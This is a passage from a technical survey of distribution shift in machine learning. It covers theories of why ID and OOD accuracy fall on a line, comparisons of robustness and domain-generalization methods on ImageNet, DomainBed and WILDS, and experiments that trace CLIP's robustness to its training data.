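Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explained the trend by the tendency of image classifiers to be right and wrong on the same pictures, without assuming anything about the shape of the data. Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each correctly labels everything that the weaker ones do. The second model also gets right one group of pictures that the first gets wrong, and the third gets right another group that the second gets wrong. If a shift changes the frequency of both groups by the same factor, the models' accuracies before and after the shift fall on a line. The more the two factors differ, the further the models are from a line.

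This argument needs two conditions:

- Stronger models must get right nearly everything that weaker models get right. Mania and Sra call the share of pictures on which the weaker model alone is right the dominance probability. Among 66 ImageNet models it was always below 9%, and below 5% for 76% of the pairs. With independent errors, it would be 12% to 18% for the three models in the example.
- The shift must not change the frequency of any pattern of success and failure too much. For every three of the 66 models, Mania and Sra compared how often each pattern occurred on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, leaving out pictures that all three got right or all three got wrong. The frequencies changed by factors between 0.69 and 1.38, plus or minus less than one percentage point.

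Neither condition alone is enough to keep the models close to a line. Without a limit on the shift, the three perfectly ordered models could have OOD accuracies of 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points off the line through the other two. With a shift as mild as ImageNetV2 but independent errors, they could score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16.3 points off. Mania and Sra prove that when both conditions hold, the middle model is at most 5.5 points off. Allowing a dominance probability of up to 5% raises that bound to 8.4 points.

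These limits are too loose to explain the precision of the trend. A line fitted to the raw percentages of the 66 models missed by at most 4.4 points, about what the argument permits, but a line fitted on probit scales missed by at most one point. Mania and Sra suggest that the good probit fit may be partly a coincidence, since two joined straight lines fit the raw percentages almost as well (an R² of 0.997 against 0.998). The argument also gives only a weak guarantee on CIFAR-10.1, because some rare patterns are much more frequent there, even though the observed fit is excellent.

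By this argument, a model could achieve effective robustness by getting pictures right other than those its predecessors get right, or by succeeding on kinds of pictures that the shift makes much more common. Mania and Sra guessed that the newly released CLIP differed from earlier models in this way, but left the analysis to later work. They also could not explain why ordinary models are so similar. The cause could be shared training data, similar designs or something else. If it is the data, then both their theory and the Gaussian model give reason to look to new data sources for robustness.

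### Random features and squared error

A third approach is to calculate the errors of a simplified neural network exactly. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) does this for networks whose first layer has fixed random weights, so that training adjusts only the last layer. The networks predict a number, and the paper measures squared error instead of accuracy. It studies covariate shift, which changes the distribution of the inputs but not the rule that connects inputs to labels. It assumes Gaussian inputs and lets the numbers of training examples, input dimensions and random features grow towards infinity together.

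Suppose the network has more random features than training examples and no penalty on its weights. Adding further features then changes the error through a single factor g, which depends on the size of the network and not on the test distribution:

E_ID = A + gB and E_OOD = A′ + gB′

Eliminating g leaves a straight line:

E_OOD = E₀ + (B′/B) · E_ID

Tripuraneni and colleagues also explain when the line is steep. They call a shift hard if the test data put relatively more weight on directions in which the training data varied little, because the network has learned least about those directions. When the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, the slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. ImageNet models show the same pattern, with a slope above 1 for greyscale test pictures and below 1 for photographs on which human annotators strongly agreed.

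The comparison is only qualitative, because the calculation concerns squared error and the ImageNet plots show classification accuracy. The relation is also linear only if the network is large enough, and it becomes strongly curved when there are fewer features than training examples. A modest penalty on the weights has little effect on the linearity.

LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022) concluded in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization* that the lines in regression and classification probably arise through different mechanisms. They analysed linear models with a penalty on large weights. The ID and OOD errors of such a model depend on as many as six numbers, and a fixed relation between the errors appears only when a single number determines all of them. They obtained a straight line for squared error, but for classification error they could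 in general prove only that ID and OOD error rise and fall together, along curves that differ between types of model. A relation much like the probit line appeared for shifts that rescale the features.

### How far the theories reach real images

A deep network is not a linear function of its input pixels, but its last layer is a linear classifier on features computed by the earlier layers. The conditions of the Gaussian model might therefore hold for the features even if they fail for the pixels. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) checked this on CIFAR-10 with independent Gaussian noise, the shift where the linear trend had fitted badly. The paper compared ordinary networks with networks after test-time adaptation, which adjusts a network using unlabelled images from the new distribution. The simplest version only recomputes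 the means and variances used to normalise the network's features.

Before adaptation, the cosine similarity between ID and OOD was 0.69 for the class centres and 0.75 for the covariances, where 1 would mean that the shift had not changed the centres' direction or the covariance's shape. After the simple adaptation, these rose to 0.99 and 0.97, and R² rose from below 0.4 to 0.99. Kim and colleagues then measured α and γ from the features, and the theory predicted a slope of 0.751, close to the fitted slope of 0.758. The match was less close in some other experiments, for example 0.782 against 0.838 for networks saved at different points in training. On one ImageNet corruption, the adapted models followed a line closely but still lost about 40 points of accuracy.

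This is the most direct evidence that the Gaussian model describes something real in deep networks, but Theorem 1 compares classifiers that share one set of features, whereas each network learns its own. Different networks fall on one line only if α/γ is nearly the same in all of them, and the theorem does not explain why it would be. In Kim and colleagues' measurements, the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.075 across architectures. Taken at face value, that would spread networks with 95% ID accuracy between about 87% and 91% OOD accuracy.

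In the simple Gaussian model, the line also passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, but the line that Baek and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.1 has an intercept of −0.216, so a model with 50% ID accuracy would have about 41% OOD accuracy. The theorem also does not explain why agreement between models follows the same line as accuracy. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) found that the lines for disagreement and error can have different intercepts in random-feature models, whereas Baek and colleagues saw a close match in neural networks.

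*Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) extends these calculations with exact formulas for the OOD error of random-feature models under an idealised form of gradient-based training. The features are still random and fixed, however. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found a different linear law for probes, which are small linear classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. Their OOD performance rose linearly with a similarity score (R² = 0.98), but the fit was weaker for probes built by a simpler method (R² = 0.79). Whether a line appears can therefore depend on the method used to build the models as well as on the shift.

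In October 2026, *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) counted only two earlier articles on how random-feature regression with a weight penalty behaves out of distribution. It argues that theorists should study shifts that change the relation between inputs and labels, which may be more common than covariate shift in tabular social and economic data. Tripuraneni and colleagues' calculation assumes that this relation stays fixed. Such shifts also matter for images when a model relies on spurious correlations, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that irrelevant features combined with wrong training labels can reverse the trend.

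Miller and colleagues acknowledge that neither their model nor the earlier hardness model can predict which real datasets will show a linear trend. Covariance explains much of the difference between two kinds of noise, but they had no comparable explanation for why simulated fog and the CIFAR-10 remakes produce such close linear fits. For a new dataset, researchers still have to test a range of models and plot the results to see whether the trend is linear.

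## Comparisons of methods designed to improve robustness

The Gaussian model implies that no training technique can move a linear classifier far above the accuracy line without new data. Large comparisons of deep networks have tested whether robustness methods do better than standard training, and on which shifts.

### The survey of ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most of the models fell into three groups: 78 standard models, used to fit the baseline; 86 models with a robustness method; and 30 models trained on much more data than the usual ImageNet training set contains. The robustness methods were mainly adversarial training, data augmentation (such as adding noise or changing the artistic style) and changes to the network's architecture.

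On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and two sets of still frames from videos, nearly all models stayed close to the baseline fit. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions had trained on extra data, and their gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5, and NoisyStudent, which used 300 million Google images, had 1.1. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had −0.2, so a large dataset alone was not enough. Even the gains are not much larger than ImageNetV2's sampling error of up to one point. CLIP, released the following year, had much higher effective robustness.

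The results were different when the shift came from small changes between neighbouring video frames. Here, ID accuracy is accuracy on one frame, and OOD accuracy counts a model as correct only if it also labels the most difficult surrounding frame correctly. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. This makes sense, since the changes between neighbouring frames are somewhat like those used in adversarial training. But adversarial training also made the models less accurate on the original frames. For ResNet-50 models, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on the first dataset and −0.7 on the second, so a user would usually have done better with the ordinary network.

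Accuracy on ImageNet-A, the set of pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, did not follow a single linear trend with ImageNet accuracy. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Choosing pictures that one network misclassified seems to have produced a test on which later networks could improve quickly, rather than an especially difficult shift.

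Many robustness methods worked on the synthetic shifts they were designed for. To test whether this carried over to natural shifts, Taori and colleagues compared each non-standard model's effective robustness on synthetic shifts with that on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 for adversarial pixel changes. Accuracy on some individual corruptions, such as blurring or brightening, predicted natural robustness better than the average over all corruptions, but training on blurred or brightened images did not produce substantial effective robustness on the dataset shifts.

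Taori and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of ImageNet with as few as 1/32 of the images or 125 of the classes. This changed accuracy but not effective robustness, at least on ImageNetV2. They noted that removing data from one source may not mimic growing a dataset with data from new sources.

### Augmentation and changes of texture

In the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues viewed data augmentation more favourably, mainly because of their results on ImageNet-R. Their method, DeepAugment, randomly alters the weights and internal signals of a network built to compress or sharpen images, then passes each training picture through that network. The resulting picture is distorted but still shows the same object. They combined DeepAugment with AugMix, which applies random mixtures of simple operations such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of colours.

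With both augmentations, a ResNet-50's accuracy on the renditions rose from 36.1% to 46.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes barely changed, from 92.1% to 92.0%. Relative robustness was therefore 10.7 points, which better ID accuracy can't explain. Taori and colleagues confirmed this in their own collection of models, where the combination had 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R. They also found that one adversarially trained network with extra layers to remove noise from its features had 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 of relative robustness. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 discussed earlier had lost accuracy on the same renditions, so the outcome depended on the network and training procedure.

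Hendrycks and colleagues explain the gains by texture. ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on surface texture, which is different in a painting or a toy, and their augmentations distort texture in training. If this explanation is right, the same augmentations should do little for shifts that leave texture alone. Two further experiments support it:

- Networks learned to classify storefronts photographed in the United States, Canada and Mexico. An ordinary network's error rate rose from 27.2% on new storefronts from those countries to 56.7% on storefronts in France. AugMix reduced the French error rate only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%.
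- On photographs of clothing with changes in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the item was hidden, the ordinary network scored 55.1 out of 100. The augmented networks scored between 55.8 and 57.3, and most of these gains matched gains on the ID test set.

The two research groups also disagreed about synthetic tests. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 real blurry photographs and found that every method that helped with simulated corruptions also helped with these. This is compatible with the weak correlations on ImageNetV2, because robustness to simulated blur can predict robustness to real blur without predicting robustness to a new collection of mostly sharp photographs.

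Extra data also had uneven effects on ImageNet-R. Pretraining on a version of ImageNet with about ten times as many labelled pictures reduced a ResNet-50's error rate only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures reduced a larger network's error rate from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram contains many artistic renditions, so ImageNet-R may not have been a distribution shift for that network.

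More recent work still finds benefits from augmentation. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) compared five augmentation methods with standard training. The methods that produced some images very close to the originals improved overall robustness, while a method that produced only distant images did not. But the overall result combines corruptions, adversarial attacks and changes of visual style, so it is weak evidence about natural shifts.

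### Training on several domains

Many methods need more information than an ordinary training set provides. In domain generalization, the training data come from several labelled sources, called domains, and the test data come from a domain the model has not seen. Researchers hope that a pattern that holds in every training domain will also hold in the new one. None of Taori and colleagues' models used such methods.

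*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test for domain generalization methods that uses seven image datasets. Two contain handwritten digits, one with a different rotation in each domain and the other with colours whose relation to the label changes between domains. The others are PACS (photos, art, cartoons and sketches), VLCS (photos from four older collections), Office-Home (household and office objects in four styles), Terra Incognita (wildlife photos from different camera locations) and DomainNet (a larger collection of images in different styles).

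They compared standard training with eight alternatives:

- CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN push the network to produce features with similar distributions in every domain.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every domain.
- Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, gives more weight to domains with larger errors.
- Mixup trains on blends of pictures from different domains.
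- MLDG rehearses the shift by treating some training domains as if they were new.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random choices of hyperparameters for each method and test domain, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Standard training averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains, compared with 67.2% for the best alternative, CORAL, and 65.5% for the worst, Group DRO. Standard training also beat the best previously published results on the four datasets they compared, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They credit this mostly to a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that other methods might improve in the same way. Some earlier gains may have come from comparing new methods with badly tuned baselines.

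Choosing hyperparameters is also a problem, since the developer has no data from the test domain to tune on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing them: by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, by accuracy on a training domain left out of training, and by accuracy on the test domain. The third is unfair, but it shows what better selection might achieve. No method beat standard training by more than one point on average under any of the three.

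The average hides a large difference on the coloured digits. When the researchers chose settings on the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% and standard training 58.5%. When they chose settings on the training domains, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. So IRM could find a better solution, but the researchers could not tell from the training data which settings would produce it. The coloured digits are unusual because they contain a deliberate spurious correlation, and critics have since argued that most benchmarks of this kind cannot show whether a method avoids such correlations.

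The WILDS datasets are more realistic and often have many more domains. Koh and colleagues tested CORAL, IRM and Group DRO on them, choosing settings with validation data from domains used for neither training nor testing. The table gives OOD scores for the eight datasets with comparable results for all four methods. Most scores are accuracies, and higher is always better.

| Dataset and shift | Standard training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
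|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, new cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1, cell images from new experiments | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, molecules with new structures | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| FMoW, later satellite images, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Amazon, reviews by new users | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
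| Py150, code from new repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| CivilComments, worst group of comments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The methods designed to improve robustness mostly did no better than standard training, and some did much worse. The Camelyon17 scores varied by six to eight points between repeated runs, so the ranking of methods on that dataset means little. CivilComments, a collection of toxic and harmless online comments, is the clear exception. It is also the only dataset in the table whose test groups all appear in training, and it is difficult only because some of those groups are rare. CORAL and IRM did better there because Koh and colleagues sampled the data so that the rare groups appeared more often.

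### Methods that use group labels

Group DRO was more successful on the problem it was designed for. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) studied data in which a known spurious correlation holds for most but not all examples. They made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. Every training picture has a group label that records the kind of bird and the background.

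Instead of the average loss (a measure of error), Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group g is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max_g E_g[loss(θ)]

where θ stands for the network's weights and E_g for the average over group g. This alone often changes little, because a large network can fit every training picture perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in all groups, and there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early, or penalised large weights much more strongly than usual, so that the network could not fit everything and had to balance the groups.

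With early stopping, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 86.0%, compared with 60.0% for standard training. On a dataset of celebrity faces where few of the blond people are men, worst-group accuracy at recognising hair colour rose from 41.1% to 88.3%. On a language task where words such as "never" are a misleading clue that two sentences contradict each other, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.7% to 77.7%. Average accuracy fell by one to four points, so a general improvement at the task cannot explain these gains, which are much larger than almost any in the ImageNet survey.

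The method requires knowing the spurious correlation in advance, labeling the groups, and having examples of the difficult groups in the training data. In WILDS, where the test domains were mostly new, it performed worse than standard training. Methods described as working without group labels can still depend on them in practice. In the comparison in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), every method used group labels at least to select the final model.

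### Comparisons with pretrained models

Most developers now fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on data for their own task. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, starting from nine models pretrained on ImageNet, and tested them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They varied the augmentation, the amount of data and which layers they trained, but didn't test objectives designed for domain generalization.

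No single choice was best in every setting. Augmentation generally raised OOD accuracy, and usually helped more when training data were scarce. With plenty of data, fine-tuning the whole network was better than training only the last layer on most tasks, but with ten examples per class, training only the last layer was better on 40% of tasks. Average OOD error also varied by architecture, from 36.4% for the best to 44.3% for the worst. But these two architectures also differed in ID error (10.1% and 14.5%) and in pretraining, so the gap is not clear evidence that one is more robust.

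Wenzel and colleagues found a clear linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy on only some dataset pairs. On others, models with almost the same ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies, all models failed on the OOD data, or the two accuracies showed no relationship. The researchers never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose. Among measures that need only one dataset, ID accuracy best predicted OOD accuracy, and adding accuracy on corrupted or adversarial images improved the prediction little. Accuracy on a different OOD dataset predicted it better than ID accuracy did.

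Models pretrained on web images and captions change the comparison more. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) started from an openly available CLIP-type model and tested it on five DomainBed datasets. They also measured how closely the model associated each test picture with its correct label before fine-tuning, and used this to split the pictures into well aligned and poorly aligned groups. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

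| Method | All pictures | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| MPA, averages the weights from different points in training | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO, keeps features close to the pretrained ones | 75.0 | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| CLIPood, keeps weights and outputs close to the pretrained ones | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
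| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CORAL again failed to beat standard training, but CLIPood beat standard training by 12.6 points, a far larger margin than any average difference in the original DomainBed study. The margin was partly due to standard fine-tuning making the pretrained model worse. CLIPood gained 6.6 points over the model before fine-tuning, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the wildlife photos of Terra Incognita, where accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.5%. On PACS, CLIPood was slightly less accurate than the model before fine-tuning. Teterwak and colleagues used each method's recommended settings and did not repeat DomainBed's hyperparameter search, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap between CLIPood and standard fine-tuning.

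The difference in results between well-aligned and poorly aligned pictures suggests that the successful methods mostly preserve what the model learned in pretraining. CLIPood was 6.3 points behind a model trained on the test domain when pictures were well aligned, and 18.7 points behind when they were poorly aligned. The model trained on the test domain also scored lower on the poorly aligned pictures, which shows that they are harder in general, but this does not explain the wider gap.

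Later comparisons support a similar conclusion. In *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025), which also uses CLIP, IRM scored 75.8% and MMD 74.6%, below CLIPood's 78.6%. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) used a stronger baseline that trains only a linear classifier on the pretrained features. With strong pretrained models, the advantage of leading methods over this baseline often shrank to nearly zero or became negative, including for MIRO on one of the models. The paper's own method kept a clear advantage, although new methods are seldom tested most severely in the papers that introduce them.

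Some published differences between methods are also no larger than the variation between attempts to run the same method. On Terra Incognita, standard training with a ResNet-50 scored 46.1% in an earlier benchmark and 49.0% when *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran it. IB-ERM had a published score of 56.4% but scored 50.3% in the rerun. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a 1.8-point improvement over the previous best result on the same dataset, and an average gain of about 1% from adding its method to others.

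Outside image classification, the results are mixed. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), no training objective was significantly better than standard training at recognising activities from phone sensors, although the networks were not pretrained. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks, mostly with pretrained components, on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals. They describe the gains of eight specialised methods over standard training as marginal, but some gains were larger. On kitchen videos with sound, the best method scored 64.9% and standard training 59.8%. On faults in electric motors, where the networks were not pretrained, the best method scored 78.2% and standard training 69.9%.

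These margins somewhat overstate the advantage of the specialised methods, because each is the gap between standard training and whichever of eight alternatives did best on the test data. MBCD did best on the kitchen videos but came last on the motor data, where a developer who had chosen it for its video results would have got higher accuracy from standard training.

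## Controlled training experiments on the source of CLIP's robustness

CLIP gained far more on natural shifts than the robustness methods in the previous section did. To find out why, researchers trained new models and tried to change one factor at a time.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training. OpenAI gathered 400 million pictures and their accompanying text from the web to train it. OpenAI's *CLIP* describes a training task in which the model receives a picture and has to pick out which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets came with it.

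The model consists of two networks. One turns the picture into a vector, and the other does the same for the text. If z is the picture's vector and z₊ is the vector of its own caption, training minimises the loss

ℓ = −ln [ exp(sim(z, z₊)/τ) / Σₙ exp(sim(z, zₙ)/τ) ]

where sim is cosine similarity, the sum runs over all the candidate captions, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are three captions with similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, that the first is correct, and that τ is 0.1. The fraction is then 20.1 / 30.2, or about 0.67, and the loss is about 0.41. Training lowers the loss by making the correct caption more similar to the picture than the others are. A loss of this kind, which compares matching pairs with mismatched ones, is contrastive. OpenAI chose it to save computing power. It had first tried to generate text from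 the picture, and the matching task was 4 to 10 times more efficient at reaching a given level of ImageNet performance.

After training, the model can do zero-shot classification, which means classifying pictures for a task without training on that task's labelled data. To tell dogs from cats, a user encodes the sentences "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the one whose encoding is more similar to the picture's. For ImageNet, the user does the same with 1,000 class names.

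### CLIP against a network of equal ImageNet accuracy

OpenAI's researchers compared their best zero-shot model with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet's labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
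| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

Because the two models are equally accurate on ImageNet, the differences are close to a direct measure of effective robustness. They are less exact for ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which cover only some of ImageNet's classes, because the models' ImageNet accuracies on those classes may differ. The largest difference, on ImageNet-A, is the least informative because ResNet-101 is a deeper version of the network that Hendrycks and colleagues used to select that dataset's pictures, so its score of 2.7% partly reflects that selection. The 5.8-point difference on ImageNetV2 is more than twice the largest gain there among the exceptions that Taori and colleagues singled out, which was 2.1 points.

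OpenAI's explanation was that benchmark accuracy is misleading for models trained on the benchmark, which it compared to students who pass an exam by studying only past papers. A network trained on ImageNet can learn patterns that hold in ImageNet but fail elsewhere, while a zero-shot model has no chance to learn them from ImageNet. A zero-shot model can still rely on a spurious correlation that its own training data share with the test set. OpenAI also acknowledged that the gain in robustness might come from the web data or the captions instead.

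### Five candidate causes

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the distribution it came from, language during training, language at test time, and the contrastive loss. OpenAI's researchers had already found that architecture and model size did not affect the robustness of their CLIP models.

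Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier experiments to assess the effect of training set size. In those experiments, training on random samples of a training set left effective robustness unchanged. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites more direct evidence from the developers of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. They found that their models trained on 15 million image-text pairs or fewer followed the same trend as OpenAI's models trained on 400 million. A large training set is still necessary for high accuracy.

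To test the effect of language, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both labels and captions. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, where photographers posted their pictures with titles, descriptions and tags. An older ImageNet release listed the pictures' web addresses, which the researchers used to recover the original text. After matching the pictures to the standard training set and removing profane text, they had 463,622 captioned pictures, more than a third of the training set. In this dataset, called ImageNet-Captions, the text contains the name of the correct class for 94% of the pictures.

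They then trained some models on the captions with CLIP's loss and others on the labels with standard supervised training. Both kinds of model used images from the same dataset and the image network from a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The optimiser and training length differed, but the earlier surveys give little reason to expect these differences to change effective robustness. The table gives accuracy in percent.

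| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all pictures | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 30% of pictures | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels, 40% of pictures | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all pictures | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

The caption model was much less accurate than the label model trained on all the pictures, so the fair comparison is with the label models trained on 30% and 40% of them. We can interpolate between those two to estimate how a label model with the caption model's ImageNet accuracy, 31.5%, would score on the other test sets. The caption model was 1.0 to 1.4 points below this estimate on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and 2.2 points above it on ObjectNet. Learning from captions therefore brought no consistent gain in robustness, and neither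 kind of model came close to the trend of OpenAI's CLIP models.

Half a million captions may be too few to learn much language from, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text network from OpenAI's finished CLIP model, which had learned from all 400 million captions. With that network held fixed, ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve. They also replaced the captions with template sentences that gave only the class name, the same information as a label. This model scored 50.5% on ImageNet, above the label model's 48.7%, but only 17.4% on ImageNet-R, where the label model scored 21.5%.

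Captions did not make ImageNet's pictures a source of robustness. Fang and colleagues then tested the reverse, whether a different set of pictures could produce robustness with almost no use of language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr pictures with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on it do have effective robustness. Their alternative to CLIP had three steps:

1. Pretrain a network on the pictures alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to match two altered versions of the same picture.
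2. Search the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes. If the text names exactly one class, give the picture that label, and otherwise discard it. This left 1.7 million pictures, 11.4% of the total, in 953 of the 1,000 classes.
3. Fine-tune the pretrained network on the labelled pictures as an ordinary classifier.

The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model with the same image network, trained on all the pictures and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The 1.1-point difference under shift is about what the difference in ImageNet accuracy would predict, so the two models had similar effective robustness. The procedure still uses captions to select and label pictures, but it involves no language model and ignores everything in a caption except class names.

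CLIP also uses language at test time, in the sentences that describe the classes. Fang and colleagues tested a trained CLIP model with more than a hundred combinations of templates, class names and synonyms, including templates made of random words. Some combinations raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect, so this robustness is no more useful than that of the half-guessing model described earlier.

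Class names can matter more when the test set has different classes from ImageNet. An ImageNet classifier can recognise a person in a video only through classes such as baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. When OpenAI's researchers gave CLIP each test set's own class names, its average effective robustness rose by 5 points. Nearly all of this came from two video datasets, where accuracy rose by 26.9 and 8.3 points. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points on ObjectNet and did not rise on the sketches and renditions, so matching the class names to the test set can't explain CLIP's advantage on sketches and renditions.

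The remaining candidate was the contrastive loss. SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV learn by comparing images with one another, and models that other researchers had pretrained with these methods on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness. MAE, a non-contrastive method, did somewhat better but was still far less robust than CLIP, for reasons that Fang and colleagues could not explain.

The remaining candidate is the training distribution, and the experiments also support it directly. Changing the source of the images changed effective robustness, while changing the supervision had little effect. Models trained on ImageNet images stayed near the ImageNet trend whether they learned from captions or labels. Models trained on YFCC were above that trend whether they learned from full captions or from labels assigned by searching for class names.

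The evidence has two important limits. First, most of these models reach only 30% to 50% accuracy on ImageNet, so the conclusion applies to OpenAI's large models only if small and large models follow the same trend. Second, Fang and colleagues compared only two sources of images. YFCC may have helped because it is more varied than ImageNet, or for some other reason.

### Six data sources and their mixtures

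Nguyen and colleagues expanded the comparison to six public sources of captioned images. They trained separate CLIP models on each source, all with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and compared the resulting trends on four shifted test sets.

| Source | Origin | Pairs, in millions | Clear advantage on |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 | – |
| LAION | Common Crawl, an archive of web pages | 15.5 | ImageNet-R |
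| CC-12M | Unspecified web pages | 9.6 | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | Reddit | 11.9 | ObjectNet |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 | – |
| Shutterstock | A stock-image site | 15.5 | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |

No source was the most robust on every test set, and on ImageNetV2 all six gave the same trend. The carefully edited Wikipedia data did not necessarily do better than data with minimal filtering. The differences seem to reflect what the pictures show. Shutterstock has many drawn illustrations, which may help with sketches and renditions. RedCaps consists mostly of photographs, which may help with ObjectNet's photographs of household objects. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

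Combining sources that help with different shifts did not give a model all of their strengths. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell on a trend between those of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs raised accuracy but did not move the trend. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the proportions, the trend moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. A mixture of all six sources, with 2.7 million pairs from each, was less robust on each test set than the best single source for that test set.

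Ordinary classifiers trained on mixtures of CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 showed the same pattern, so the pattern does not depend on captions. Averaging the outputs of models trained on separate sources gave roughly the same trend as training one model on the mixture. A developer can therefore estimate the effect of adding a source without retraining on all the data.

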